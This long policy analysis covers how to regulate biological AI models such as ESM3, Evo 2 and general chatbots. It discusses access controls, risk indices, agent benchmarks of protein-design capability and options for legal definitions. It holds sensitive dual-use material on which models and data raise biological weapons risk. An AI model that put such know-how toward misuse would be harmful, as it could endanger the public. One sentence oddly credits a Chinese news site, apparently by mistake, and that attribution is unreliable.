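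*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article, argues that voluntary assessment will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard method. The article compares biological models with research on human subjects and live Ebola virus, where scientists do not rely on voluntary ethics alone. The comparison supports formal oversight of the riskiest models but not the same oversight for every model, since most biology experiments involve nothing as dangerous as Ebola.

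### Leaving data out of training

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are the best-known models whose developers removed training data for safety. Epoch AI reports that both teams excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences so that the models would learn less about them. This approach suits an open-weight model because it does not depend on a filter running on the developer's server. However, a model that knows less about viruses is also less useful for developing vaccines against them.

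People who have a model's weights can undo such exclusions through further training. The exclusions still help, because the model lacks the ability when it is first downloaded. But a regulator should not treat them as equal to keeping a model on a controlled server. Epoch AI likewise warns against taking a safeguard's presence as proof that a model cannot cause harm.

### Matching access to risk

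A developer can also control who uses the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting tools into four risk levels. Developers would release tools at level 1, the lowest, to everyone. At levels 2 to 4, they would first check that users had a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at higher levels.

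The checks also depend on whether users get the model's weights or only API access. A developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded it, but can monitor requests sent through an API. Carter and Butchello would therefore let a developer who offers only an API apply the checks for a lower risk level. They also point out that withholding the weights achieves little if the code and data are public and training is cheap, because a skilled user could train an equivalent model.

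EvolutionaryScale already does something similar by offering the largest ESM3 model only through an API and releasing ESM3-open for academic research. The proposal would make such decisions more consistent and base them on risk instead of commercial interest.

The proposal also avoids most of the problems with legal labels. It covers tools trained on biological data and intended for biological predictions, insights or designs. It sets no minimum compute and has no test of generality. ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 fit this definition, but GPT-6.2 Astra probably does not, because OpenAI intended it for general use.

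The main difficulty is that someone has to assign the risk level, and for now that would usually be the developer. Carter and Butchello describe their guidance as a starting point that different groups of developers would need to adapt. They also worry that requiring a university email address, for example, could unfairly exclude legitimate scientists who work elsewhere. They want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would give small laboratories a reason to take part.

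Managed access could also affect what chatbots can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with a biological tool may have capabilities that are not apparent when developers test each one alone. A developer whose framework covers only the agent can find these capabilities by testing the agent with the right tools, but new tools appear constantly. Some experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that an API with basic user checks could make it harder for chatbots and other automated software to reach a tool.

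### Differences among the developers that are covered

Even for models that are clearly covered, the results of risk assessments are hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 study by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they assess biological risks. The AI Act and its voluntary code of practice leave these choices largely to the companies.

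The three companies' own biological thresholds illustrate the problem. Each is about how much help a model gives, but they measure the help differently:

- Google DeepMind compares it with a baseline without generative AI.
- OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic gives no baseline year for its threshold on known weapons. For new weapons, it gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

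Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions, without either making a mistake.

GovAI also found that providers have concentrated on standard public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer restrictions. A biologist with such access might be able to use capabilities that are blocked in the public version, so assessing only the public version would not be enough. Outsiders also have little information about how providers respond to new evidence of biological risk, before or after release.

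GovAI recommends that providers evaluate trusted-access releases, report biological test results in a standard format and state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised code. A standard format could also help developers of specialised models who want to publish an assessment voluntarily, but tests written for chatbots would need adapting for models that cannot answer questions.

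## Assessing scientific models by what they can do

Most tests for biological risk measure how much a chatbot can help a person, and testers cannot put the same questions to a model that returns only strings of amino acids. This focus on chatbots comes partly from Sandbrink's 2023 paper, which introduced the term "biological design tool" and distinguished such tools from chatbots. Later evidence has weakened the distinction, because chatbots can now operate some of these tools and do some of their work.

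### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink argued that LLMs mainly make biology easier to misuse. Past weapons efforts often failed for lack of knowledge or organisation, even when they employed trained scientists. An LLM can combine knowledge from many fields, explain it at the reader's level and point out problems the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected later versions to help with failed experiments and give instructions to laboratory robots. Such help would let more people do what some experts can already do, so it would not make the worst possible attack any worse.

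Biological design tools mainly increase the worst harm that anyone could cause. A tool that designs new proteins, and perhaps one day whole organisms, could let a skilled group make something more dangerous than anything in nature. Such tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more appealing to governments that had found them too unreliable to use. A novice would gain little, because using the tool takes expertise and turning a design into a physical agent takes more.

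Sandbrink set out the combined effects in a diagram with four cells:

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | few people can cause large-scale harm | more people can reach existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | a higher ceiling for those few | a higher ceiling, within reach of more people |

Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and did not expect LLMs and biological design tools to remain separate. Design tools might also lower barriers to misuse if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and LLMs fine-tuned on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

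In the meantime, the distinction gave policymakers a reason to treat chatbots and design tools separately. A tester can find out whether a chatbot lowers barriers by comparing novices who have it with novices who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift". Testing whether a design tool raises the ceiling involves finding out whether an expert can now make something that was impossible before, and a full answer may require dangerous laboratory work. The "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reflect these two concerns.

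GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds practical reasons for separate rules. Many research groups in different countries produce biological tools, so self-regulation is less likely to succeed and compliance is harder to secure. The paper also discusses red-teaming, which is often proposed for chatbots. Red-teamers need to recognise an unacceptable answer, which is difficult when the answer is a protein nobody has seen before.

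### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to assess biological tools by what they can do. They completed their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in a set of seminar slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

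The researchers began with eight categories, each defined by a tool's function:

- viral vector design (a vector is a virus that scientists adapt to carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- design of small biological molecules
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of a pathogen's properties
- prediction of how a pathogen and its host interact
- modelling of the immune system and vaccine design
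- design, simulation and automation of experiments.

In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They rated each tool on three criteria: what a malicious user could gain from it (misuse-relevant capability), how well developed it is (maturity), and how easily someone can get it (availability). They combined the ratings into a composite score, so a worrying function counts for more in a reliable free download than in an unreliable prototype.

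RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warranted case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source. Restricting access to those tools now would achieve little, because people already have copies.

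The researchers picked the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities, so the 23% rated Red can't be generalized to all biological tools. The 13 Red tools are only about 1% of the 1,131 the researchers found, though they scored only the 57. A tool rated Red may still do more good than harm, since some of the same functions help vaccine designers, and Zakaria recommends adding a cost-benefit analysis to future assessments.

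An index of this kind can exempt many tools from scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves most defensive and analytic tools out of its main concern, including those that classify or interpret harmless data. A tool's function is a better reason to exempt it than its small size or its inability to write English.

Manlangit and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check most of the ratings, because the public version of the index does not name the 57 tools. Withholding the names avoids advertising the most dangerous tools, but it would be a problem if a regulator relied on the index, because developers could not see how their models compared with others.

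Two of the names have since become public. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index gave high priority to ESM3 and to EVEscape, which predicts how viruses may change to avoid immunity. ESM3 is therefore a priority when models are assessed by capability, even though it probably falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models and is certainly below the compute threshold in the US state laws.

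The index also has a boundary problem, because it covers only "AI-enabled biological tools" and could leave out a general chatbot with the same capability as a tool it includes. Zakaria acknowledges that the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring, and warns that fixed categories miss risks that arise where technologies combine.

RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, because it considers existing assessments mostly static. The observatory will use software to look for new tools and help sort them for expert review. It will also give developers a calculator that estimates a model's risk from its features and planned form of release. Very few developers of biological models publish a risk assessment. The calculator could make a first assessment much cheaper for a university group, though RAND says it will not work as a safety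 certificate.

### Chatbots that operate specialist tools

Sandbrink's bottom-right cell depends on whether an LLM can help someone use a design tool. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues tested this for SecureBio in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), where "BAIM" means biological AI model. In the ABLE benchmark, an LLM agent (a chatbot that can search the web and run software) works through a computational protein-design project with possible harmful uses. The researchers withheld the target protein's name, the property to be changed and the scoring details.

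The agent writes a plan for the whole project, then attempts eight separate tasks, including finding information, choosing software, running a design tool and judging designs from the output of AlphaFold 3. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The researchers ran every model ten times on each task. They also had 11 specialists in protein design or related fields do three of the nine tasks without AI help.

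Of the 15 models tested, all from 2025, seven Anthropic and OpenAI models refused every task, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the rest. The table gives average scores for the tasks that the specialists also did, and includes GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| | Writing a plan | Running a design tool | Choosing the best designs |
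|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Human specialists | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The planning result probably overstates the models' ability. The specialists had one hour, and a language model graded the plans for completeness, which favours long, thorough answers that chatbots write easily. GPT-OSS wrote the most complete plan and then failed at the practical work, so a good plan is weak evidence of ability. The score for choosing designs is more convincing, because an algorithm marked the answers against a fixed list.

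When they ran the design tool, specialists who had used such software before averaged 0.94, against 0.72 for the four who had not. With so few people in the second group, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, familiarity with the software matters more than general training in biology, and an LLM could make up for a lack of that familiarity.

Success on single tasks does not add up to success on the project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing all eight by multiplying the rates of perfect scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the only model with at least one perfect score on every task, the sum is:

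1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027

The model would therefore get everything right about once in 37 attempts. Most of its failures were on two tasks that required judgement about the protein. This estimate overstates the agent's ability in some ways, because the researchers had installed the software in advance and gave the agent the correct answers to earlier steps where it needed them. But it may understate how often the agent would produce a useful design, which may not need a perfect score on every step.

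ABLE also did not measure uplift, because nobody compared people working with an LLM against people working without one. For safety, the researchers chose not to make any of the proteins. The results therefore support the claim that LLMs can do much of the work of operating these tools, but do not show how much further a novice would get with their help.

Lee and colleagues, at RAND, ran a similar study with seven LLMs. They asked 61 questions about which biological tool to use, each in a multiple-choice and an open form. Many models scored around 80% when a question described a function, such as designing a protein. All did worse when the question described a realistic project and left the model to work out which function the project needed.

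The team then had agents carry out simple exercises with ESM3 and EVEscape. One ESM3 exercise was to redesign the harmless fluorescent protein from EvolutionaryScale's own demonstration. The agents ran ESM3 on a local computer, which implies they used the open version. Most agents could sometimes do the exercises, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from mishandled data or from errors in working unsupervised. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to guess what information it needs.

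Later models are better at such work. In 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off and found that it excelled at protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. It also set new records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Because the filters were off, these results come closer to measuring what the model can do than ABLE's results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were all refusals.

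These tests weaken the case for treating the models separately more than they weaken Sandbrink's reasoning, because the diagram already allowed for combining them. A regulator who assesses ESM3 on its own may assume that only experts can use it, and one who assesses a chatbot on its own may miss what it can do with ESM3.

### Chatbots that design proteins themselves

OpenAI's GPT-6 results of November 2026 go further because the chatbot did part of the design tool's job. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the proteins and specialist models did the rest. Of the 322 designs, 10.9% bound one of the five targets.

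GPT-6.2's reliance on specialist models matters less than its lower success rate. RFdiffusion, the specialist tool in OpenAI's comparison, also designs only shapes, and scientists normally use another model to find a sequence for them. Allowing for random variation in a sample of 322, GPT-6.2's true success rate would be between about 8% and 15%, below the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. However, the figures come from separate experiments. The RFdiffusion paper also dates from 2023, and current specialist tools are harder to match.

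In the second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned existing sequences. Besides the 70% success rate with nanobodies, 凤凰网 reports that 179 of 272 fragments (66%) based on five therapeutic antibodies still bound their targets. These rates are much higher because the model started from proteins that already worked and had to keep them working. They are not success rates for designing a protein from scratch.

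OpenAI also tested a newer, unreleased model on MotifBench, a computer test in which a model must design a protein around a required structural feature. The model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less than that for GPT-6.2. Nobody has yet confirmed the result in a laboratory, but it suggests that OpenAI's general models are still improving quickly at this task.

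GPT-6 also differs from a specialist tool in that users can direct it in ordinary language. For one target, the model proposed ways two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. A model that both designs proteins and takes instructions from non-specialists falls into both of Sandbrink's categories. However, OpenAI tested binding, which is a fairly simple function, and the results don't cover the complex properties that would raise the ceiling of harm.

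GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answers in words like any other LLM, but its purpose is as specialised as that of many biological design tools. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes it as the company's first frontier model built for a specific field. It is designed for biology and drug discovery, and connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI offers it only to approved users.

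### Where specialist models still lead

Teran wrote the scan for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mostly from interviews and publications up to April 2026. It reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Its main example is a *Nature Communications* benchmarking study, which found that general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene is and which mutations change that activity. Fine-tuning might close the gap.

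This finding is consistent with the GPT-6 results because it compares large biological models with smaller ones, and GPT-6 is neither. It is evidence against the assumption that a broad biological model is the most capable one in its field. According to Teran, new evaluations also show that biological foundation models struggle with cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of mutations in viruses. A rule that covers only the broadest models could therefore miss the best tool for a dangerous task.

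The specialist tools are also still improving. RFdiffusion3, released as open source in December 2025, combines abilities that used to require separate models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Experts told Teran that such advances were refinements more than fundamental changes.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers doubt that either kind of model has increased the danger much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin and colleagues, reviews the evidence on whether LLMs help with information and planning, and whether biological tools help make new biological agents. It finds the existing studies early, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. It concludes that, on the evidence then available, existing models of both kinds posed no immediate risk.

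The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar view of biological tools in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Their committee found that the tools could design fairly simple structures, such as single molecules, but not a new virus. It named the lack of suitable training data as a major obstacle.

The committee's finding about viruses now needs qualifying. Lee and colleagues and Zakaria both cite an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuned versions of the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. The experiment shows that a claim about what "current tools" cannot do may become outdated within a year, but it does not show that anyone could design a human pathogen, because bacteriophages have small genomes and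 cannot infect people.

The claim about LLMs is also out of date. When Peppin and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded at an AlphaFold task 10% of the time, and that other models, including o1, scored zero. In ABLE, the best models now operate protein-design software about as well as specialists, though the tasks are different, so the scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI also judged in April 2026 that their newest models gave meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not the expert-level help needed for a novel catastrophic weapon.

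Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the sceptics' conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They want benchmarks based on what success at a task actually requires, but warn that better benchmarks alone may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Other evidence still favours the sceptics. Teran describes the results of early studies of novices doing laboratory work with LLMs as mixed, and considers such studies much more informative about real risk than ordinary benchmarks. The gap between designing something on a computer and making it is still a significant constraint. Laboratory automation is narrowing that gap. For example, GPT-5 has designed and run 36,000 experiments through the company Ginkgo Bioworks. But automated laboratories still handle only particular kinds of work. Lee and colleagues also cite research suggesting that tools have trouble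 making large changes to a protein while keeping it functional.

The sceptics' criticism of the evidence therefore holds up better than their conclusion about what the models could do. There is now good evidence that LLMs can use biological tools and design some proteins. It is much less certain whether these abilities have made a successful attack more likely, and neither ABLE nor the GPT-6 experiments could settle that question.

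### Whether compute predicts biological capability

A compute threshold helps find dangerous models only if models with more compute are generally more dangerous. GovAI calls it an open question how well compute indicates the capability and risk of biological tools.

Compute predicts performance among similar models. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions of the protein model GPT-4b micro, trained on larger datasets, made predictable gains in sequence prediction and on protein benchmarks. But OpenAI adds that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether models with higher scores are more useful in practice.

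The relationship between compute and performance is much weaker across different kinds of model. RFdiffusion came from a university laboratory and almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the compute behind GPT-6.2, yet it had the higher success rate. Most of the compute in a general model goes into learning other things. In the DNA study in Teran's scan, specialised models also outperformed broad ones.

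Epoch AI thinks that data matters more than compute in biology, and that compute may predict misuse potential even less well than it predicts other abilities. For example, Evo 2's developers left some pathogen-related sequences out of its training data. If they had replaced those sequences with an equal amount of harmless data, training would have used the same compute as with the sequences included, so both versions would have fallen on the same side of any compute threshold.

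Good data is also becoming harder for outsiders to see. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs credits large gains in its newest drug-design system to private data and methods. Another company, Boltz, is training models on unpublished data from the drug maker Pfizer. Two models of the same size could therefore differ greatly in ability, and only their developers would know why.

For the test models, compute and the published evidence about biological capability point in different directions:

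| Model | Highest compute threshold exceeded | Published evidence about biological capability |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | none | ESM3 is a high priority in the Global Risk Index |
| Evo 2, largest | 10²⁴ | fine-tuned Evo models designed working bacteriophages |
| AlphaFold 3 | unknown | Google DeepMind found no material increase in risk over similar tools |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably 10²⁶ | GPT-6.2 designed binding proteins, with help from specialist models |
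| Weather model | depends on the developer | none, and no reason to expect any |

The evidence in the last column is uneven. An independent team rated ESM3, but Google DeepMind assessed its own model. Lee and colleagues do not specify which version of ESM3 the index covered, though availability was one of the criteria and only the open version can be downloaded. Even so, a regulator who ranked these models by compute alone would put ESM3-open at or near the bottom and might put a large weather model close to the top.

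Compute still has one advantage over capability tests, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and by then the developer may already have promised to release the weights.

Regulators also need a standard to compare capability scores with. Several experts told Teran that the field has produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. Until someone sets that limit, a regulator can use a Red rating or a score of 0.9 on ABLE to identify a model that deserves attention, but not to decide whether its developer should be allowed to release it.

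## Writing a definition that covers the intended models

Suppose a legislature wants a rule that requires developers to assess dangerous biological models before release but doesn't apply to other scientists. Its drafters could define the covered models in at least seven ways, and some models would be covered under one definition but not another.

To compare them, the drafter first needs a view of which models the rule should cover. On the published evidence, these include ESM3-open, Evo 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as two others:

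- EVEscape, the virus-prediction tool that the Global Risk Index treats as a high priority
- a version of Evo 2 that researchers fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses, which the original developers had left out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

The rule does not need to cover AlphaFold 3 if Google DeepMind's own assessment of it is right. It also does not need to cover the weather, video and robot-control models. These are judgements, and a drafter who disagreed about one model would judge some of the options differently.

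A definition also has to be workable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, suggests three considerations for any threshold: how early a developer can tell whether a model meets it, how easy that is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### Defining a model by its output or breadth

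The simplest option is a list of modalities:

> an AI model built to analyse or generate protein, DNA or RNA sequences or structures

A developer knows on the first day of a project whether this definition applies, and an outsider can usually tell from the published paper. Nobody has to count operations or decide whether a protein sequence is "language", as Hopkins wants the EU's AI Office to do. The definition covers small models as well as large ones.

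The list's main drawback is that it covers a very large number of harmless tools. The word "built" excludes GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI built it for general use. If the drafter wrote "able to" instead, the rule would cover Astra and nearly every other chatbot, because any of them can write out a string of amino-acid letters.

A second option is to test for generality within one science:

> a model that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks within a scientific field, whether or not it can do anything outside that field

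This wording settles a question that the EU and California left open. It suits models that many other scientists build on and whose eventual uses the developer cannot foresee. It would cover all three sizes of ESM3 because, as Qureshi and colleagues note, they have the same core functions.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate task. Predicting how mutations affect an enzyme and predicting how they affect an antibody could be one task or two. A drafter could count each separately reported benchmark as a task, but developers choose which benchmarks to report. The wording also applies to every science, so it could cover a broad model of the atmosphere unless the drafter limited it to biology.

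### Defining a model by its compute

A compute threshold for biological data could read:

> a model whose training included more than 10²³ operations on biological sequence data, whatever else it included

The last phrase avoids the problem with "primarily" in the US rules because it is based on the amount of biological training rather than its share of the total. Like other compute thresholds, it would let most academic groups see early that they were exempt.

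ESM3-open would also be exempt, since its training took about 1/37 of the threshold. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra would be exempt, and only OpenAI could check. If its training took 10²⁶ operations in total, it would reach the 10²³ threshold once biological sequences accounted for 0.1% of them.

*AI and biosecurity*, the 2024 policy article led by researchers at Johns Hopkins, suggested a much higher figure. Its first trigger covered models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. No known biological model comes close to that figure. The article accepted this narrow scope, arguing that trying to control "a vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good. For smaller models, it relied on a second trigger based on how sensitive their data was.

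### Defining a model by sensitive training data

That second trigger applied to models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. The article's example was new data linking viral genes to traits that matter for pandemic spread.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it, and each level has its own conditions for access.

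| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | open |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | for users with a verified identity |
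| 3 | traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in families likely to infect humans | for approved uses |
| 4 | how variants exceed known natural viruses in such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | after screening in advance |

Some evidence suggests that training data affects what these models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues report that excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related benchmarks, and that Evo 2 did poorly on comparable tasks for human viruses. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data it was missing, its predictions improved.

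The proposal controls access to new data and does not directly regulate models, but at the higher levels, controlling data is hard to separate from regulating models. Scientists would bring their code to a secure computing facility, and only checked results could leave it. They could not take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, which amounts to a ban on releasing that model openly.

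A drafter could also make the scale a trigger for the duty to assess risk:

> a model trained or fine-tuned on data at Biosecurity Data Level 1 or above, with any amount of compute

This covers small and fine-tuned models and does not affect most of biology. It could also make open release safer. If people cannot get the data needed to restore a missing ability, a developer has less reason to keep the original model closed. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern was not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

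The scale's levels above 0 all concern viruses, so data on dangerous bacteria and toxins stays at level 0. The scale also assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a model than the sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements, and that the levels would need revision if this approach works widely.

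The wording also needs work. The paper criticises existing US research policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but uses the same phrase to define every level from 1 to 4. It proposes an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace the general wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

### Defining a model by its capabilities

A capability test comes closest to what the legislature wants:

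> a model that could materially help someone create a pathogen with pandemic potential or make one more harmful, including after fine-tuning that users could readily carry out

The same words apply to a chatbot and a protein model, and they would still apply if developers changed their methods. The wording needs to mention fine-tuning because testing only the released model could miss abilities that users add later. *AI and biosecurity* notes that within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, although those viruses were harmless.

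A regulator would need a test to go with the definition, and no such test exists for most biological models. *AI and biosecurity* suggests using safe stand-ins. For example, evaluators could set a passing mark in advance, then check whether an automated laboratory system can make a harmless pathogen without human help.

In its 2024 paper on biological tools, GovAI suggested an easier first step, in which governments would list the capabilities that worry them and search published research for signs that existing models have them. This requires no dangerous experiments, but governments would find a model only after its developer had described it publicly, when many people may already have downloaded it.

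Even a good capability test has a timing problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out in the California report that a developer who learns only after deployment that a rule applies can't be expected to have followed it when managing training data. A capability test is therefore better for deciding what a developer must do with a finished model than for deciding who must take precautions during training.

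### Regulating the developer or the use

The drafter could avoid defining a model at all and regulate firms instead:

> a developer that spends more than $100 million a year on AI must assess every model it releases

The company could not avoid the rules by describing a model differently. Some of its assessments would be unnecessary, but the assessment for a weather model might need only a single sentence.

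A more serious problem is that such a rule misses models built outside large companies. A start-up made ESM3, a non-profit institute led the work on Evo 2, and academic researchers built EVEscape. The California report advises against general tests of company size for a similar reason, noting that DeepSeek built an influential model as a small company. It adds that such tests can cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. California's legislature adopted a revenue test three months later, although it applies only to companies that also pass the compute threshold.

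Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses and consequences:

> no one may use an AI system of any kind to create or enhance a listed pathogen without a licence

This wording will not go out of date when developers change their methods. It also covers combinations of systems. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to coordinate multiple biological tools from the first idea to the laboratory work, and no definition of a single model covers that combination.

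The United States already has a rule of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a July 2026 federal policy on high-risk research covers plans to make or modify a dangerous biological agent derived from computer modelling. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

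A rule on uses does not require the developer to test anything before release, and a person planning an attack will not apply for a licence. Wang and colleagues accept technical definitions as a last resort when rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

Biological models meet the first condition fairly well, because a penalty after a pandemic would come too late. Whether they meet the second is more doubtful. The possible harm is severe, but researchers disagree about how plausible it is, and it would result from both laboratory work and a model. Whether a definition meets the third condition depends largely on how many harmless models it covers.

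### The options compared

In the table, "caught" means that the rule covers a model it should cover, and "missed" means that it fails to cover such a model. "Needless" means that the rule covers a model it doesn't need to cover, and "outside" means that it correctly excludes one. "Use only" means that the rule would punish misuse of the model but place no duty on the developer.

The table uses the sample wording above, on the assumption that a working capability test exists, that the original model's compute counts toward a fine-tuned model's total, and that a large technology company built the weather, video and robot models.

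| Model | Modality list | Breadth in one science | Compute on biology | Sensitive data | Capability test | Large developer | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | caught | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed | use only |
| Evo 2 | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught | missed, unless NVIDIA counts as a developer | use only |
| Evo 2, fine-tuned on viruses | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed | use only |
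| EVEscape | caught | missed | missed | caught | caught | missed | use only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | missed | caught | unclear | unclear | caught | caught | use only |
| AlphaFold 3 | needless | outside | unclear | needless | outside | needless | outside |
| Weather, video and robot models | outside | outside | outside | outside | outside | needless | outside |

The capability test gets every row right, but only because the table assumes regulators have a test that they do not have. Among the options available now, the test of breadth gets the most rows right, with EVEscape its only error. The modality list makes two errors, but it is the only available option that covers ESM3-open, both versions of Evo 2 and EVEscape. The table understates how many harmless models the list would wrongly cover, since it includes only one harmless biological model, AlphaFold 3, and there are many hundreds of others.

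A test of breadth misses EVEscape because the model does only one task, but that task is why the Global Risk Index gave it a high priority. A definition based on breadth within biology would fix how ESM3 is treated, but it would still assume that broad models are the dangerous ones, and that assumption is weak in biology.

The two versions of Evo 2 get different results under the sensitive-data trigger. A good argument for this is that the Arc Institute, which left out the viral data, has no duty, while whoever adds the data back does. But someone who adds it for a bad purpose will not report it. The genomes of known viruses are also already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data.

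Moving the trigger to level 3 would not help. It would miss the fine-tuned model, because viral sequences without notes on their function are at level 1. A trigger at level 1 covers that model but also wrongly covers AlphaFold 3, because the protein structures used to train AlphaFold 3 almost certainly included viral ones.

The modality list does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra. This omission matters less because the EU and state laws on general-purpose models already require OpenAI to assess Astra's biological risks, assuming that it exceeds their compute thresholds. A country with such a law could add a separate rule for specialist models instead of writing one definition for both. In a country without such a law, the list would leave a large gap.

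### Combining a simple list with a closer check

A drafter can also use one option to find models and another to decide what their developers must do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute only as an easy first filter for models that may need closer scrutiny. For biological models, a modality list is a better first filter because dangerous ones can be too small for a compute filter to catch.

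Rough arithmetic shows why the second stage matters. Epoch AI's 2026 database has 1,196 models, nearly all of them biological. A short risk assessment of two working days for each model would take about 2,400 days in total, or 11 years of one person's work. A three-month evaluation of each would take about 300 years. Fully evaluating only one model in twenty would take 15 years, plus the 11 for the short assessments. The durations are assumptions, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

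The short assessment could ask what the model does, whether its training data included human pathogens and how the developer plans to release it. RAND's planned risk calculator would collect similar information. A regulator would still have to check some of the answers. The California report warns that widespread non-compliance followed when an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them.

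### What the rules would cost researchers

Large AI companies have lawyers and testing teams, but a typical developer of biological models is a university group. GovAI expects more groups to become able to build such models as computing gets cheaper, and warns that some might move abroad to avoid regulation.

*AI and biosecurity* examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 83% had authors in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had a US author. A US rule could therefore have covered most of the largest models in 2024, but it would have been much less effective for small ones, which come from many more countries.

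Leaving the matter to developers also has a drawback, because scientists do not appear to be holding back the riskier tools. The count of tools cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* showed no correlation between how easily people could misuse a tool and how freely they could get it.

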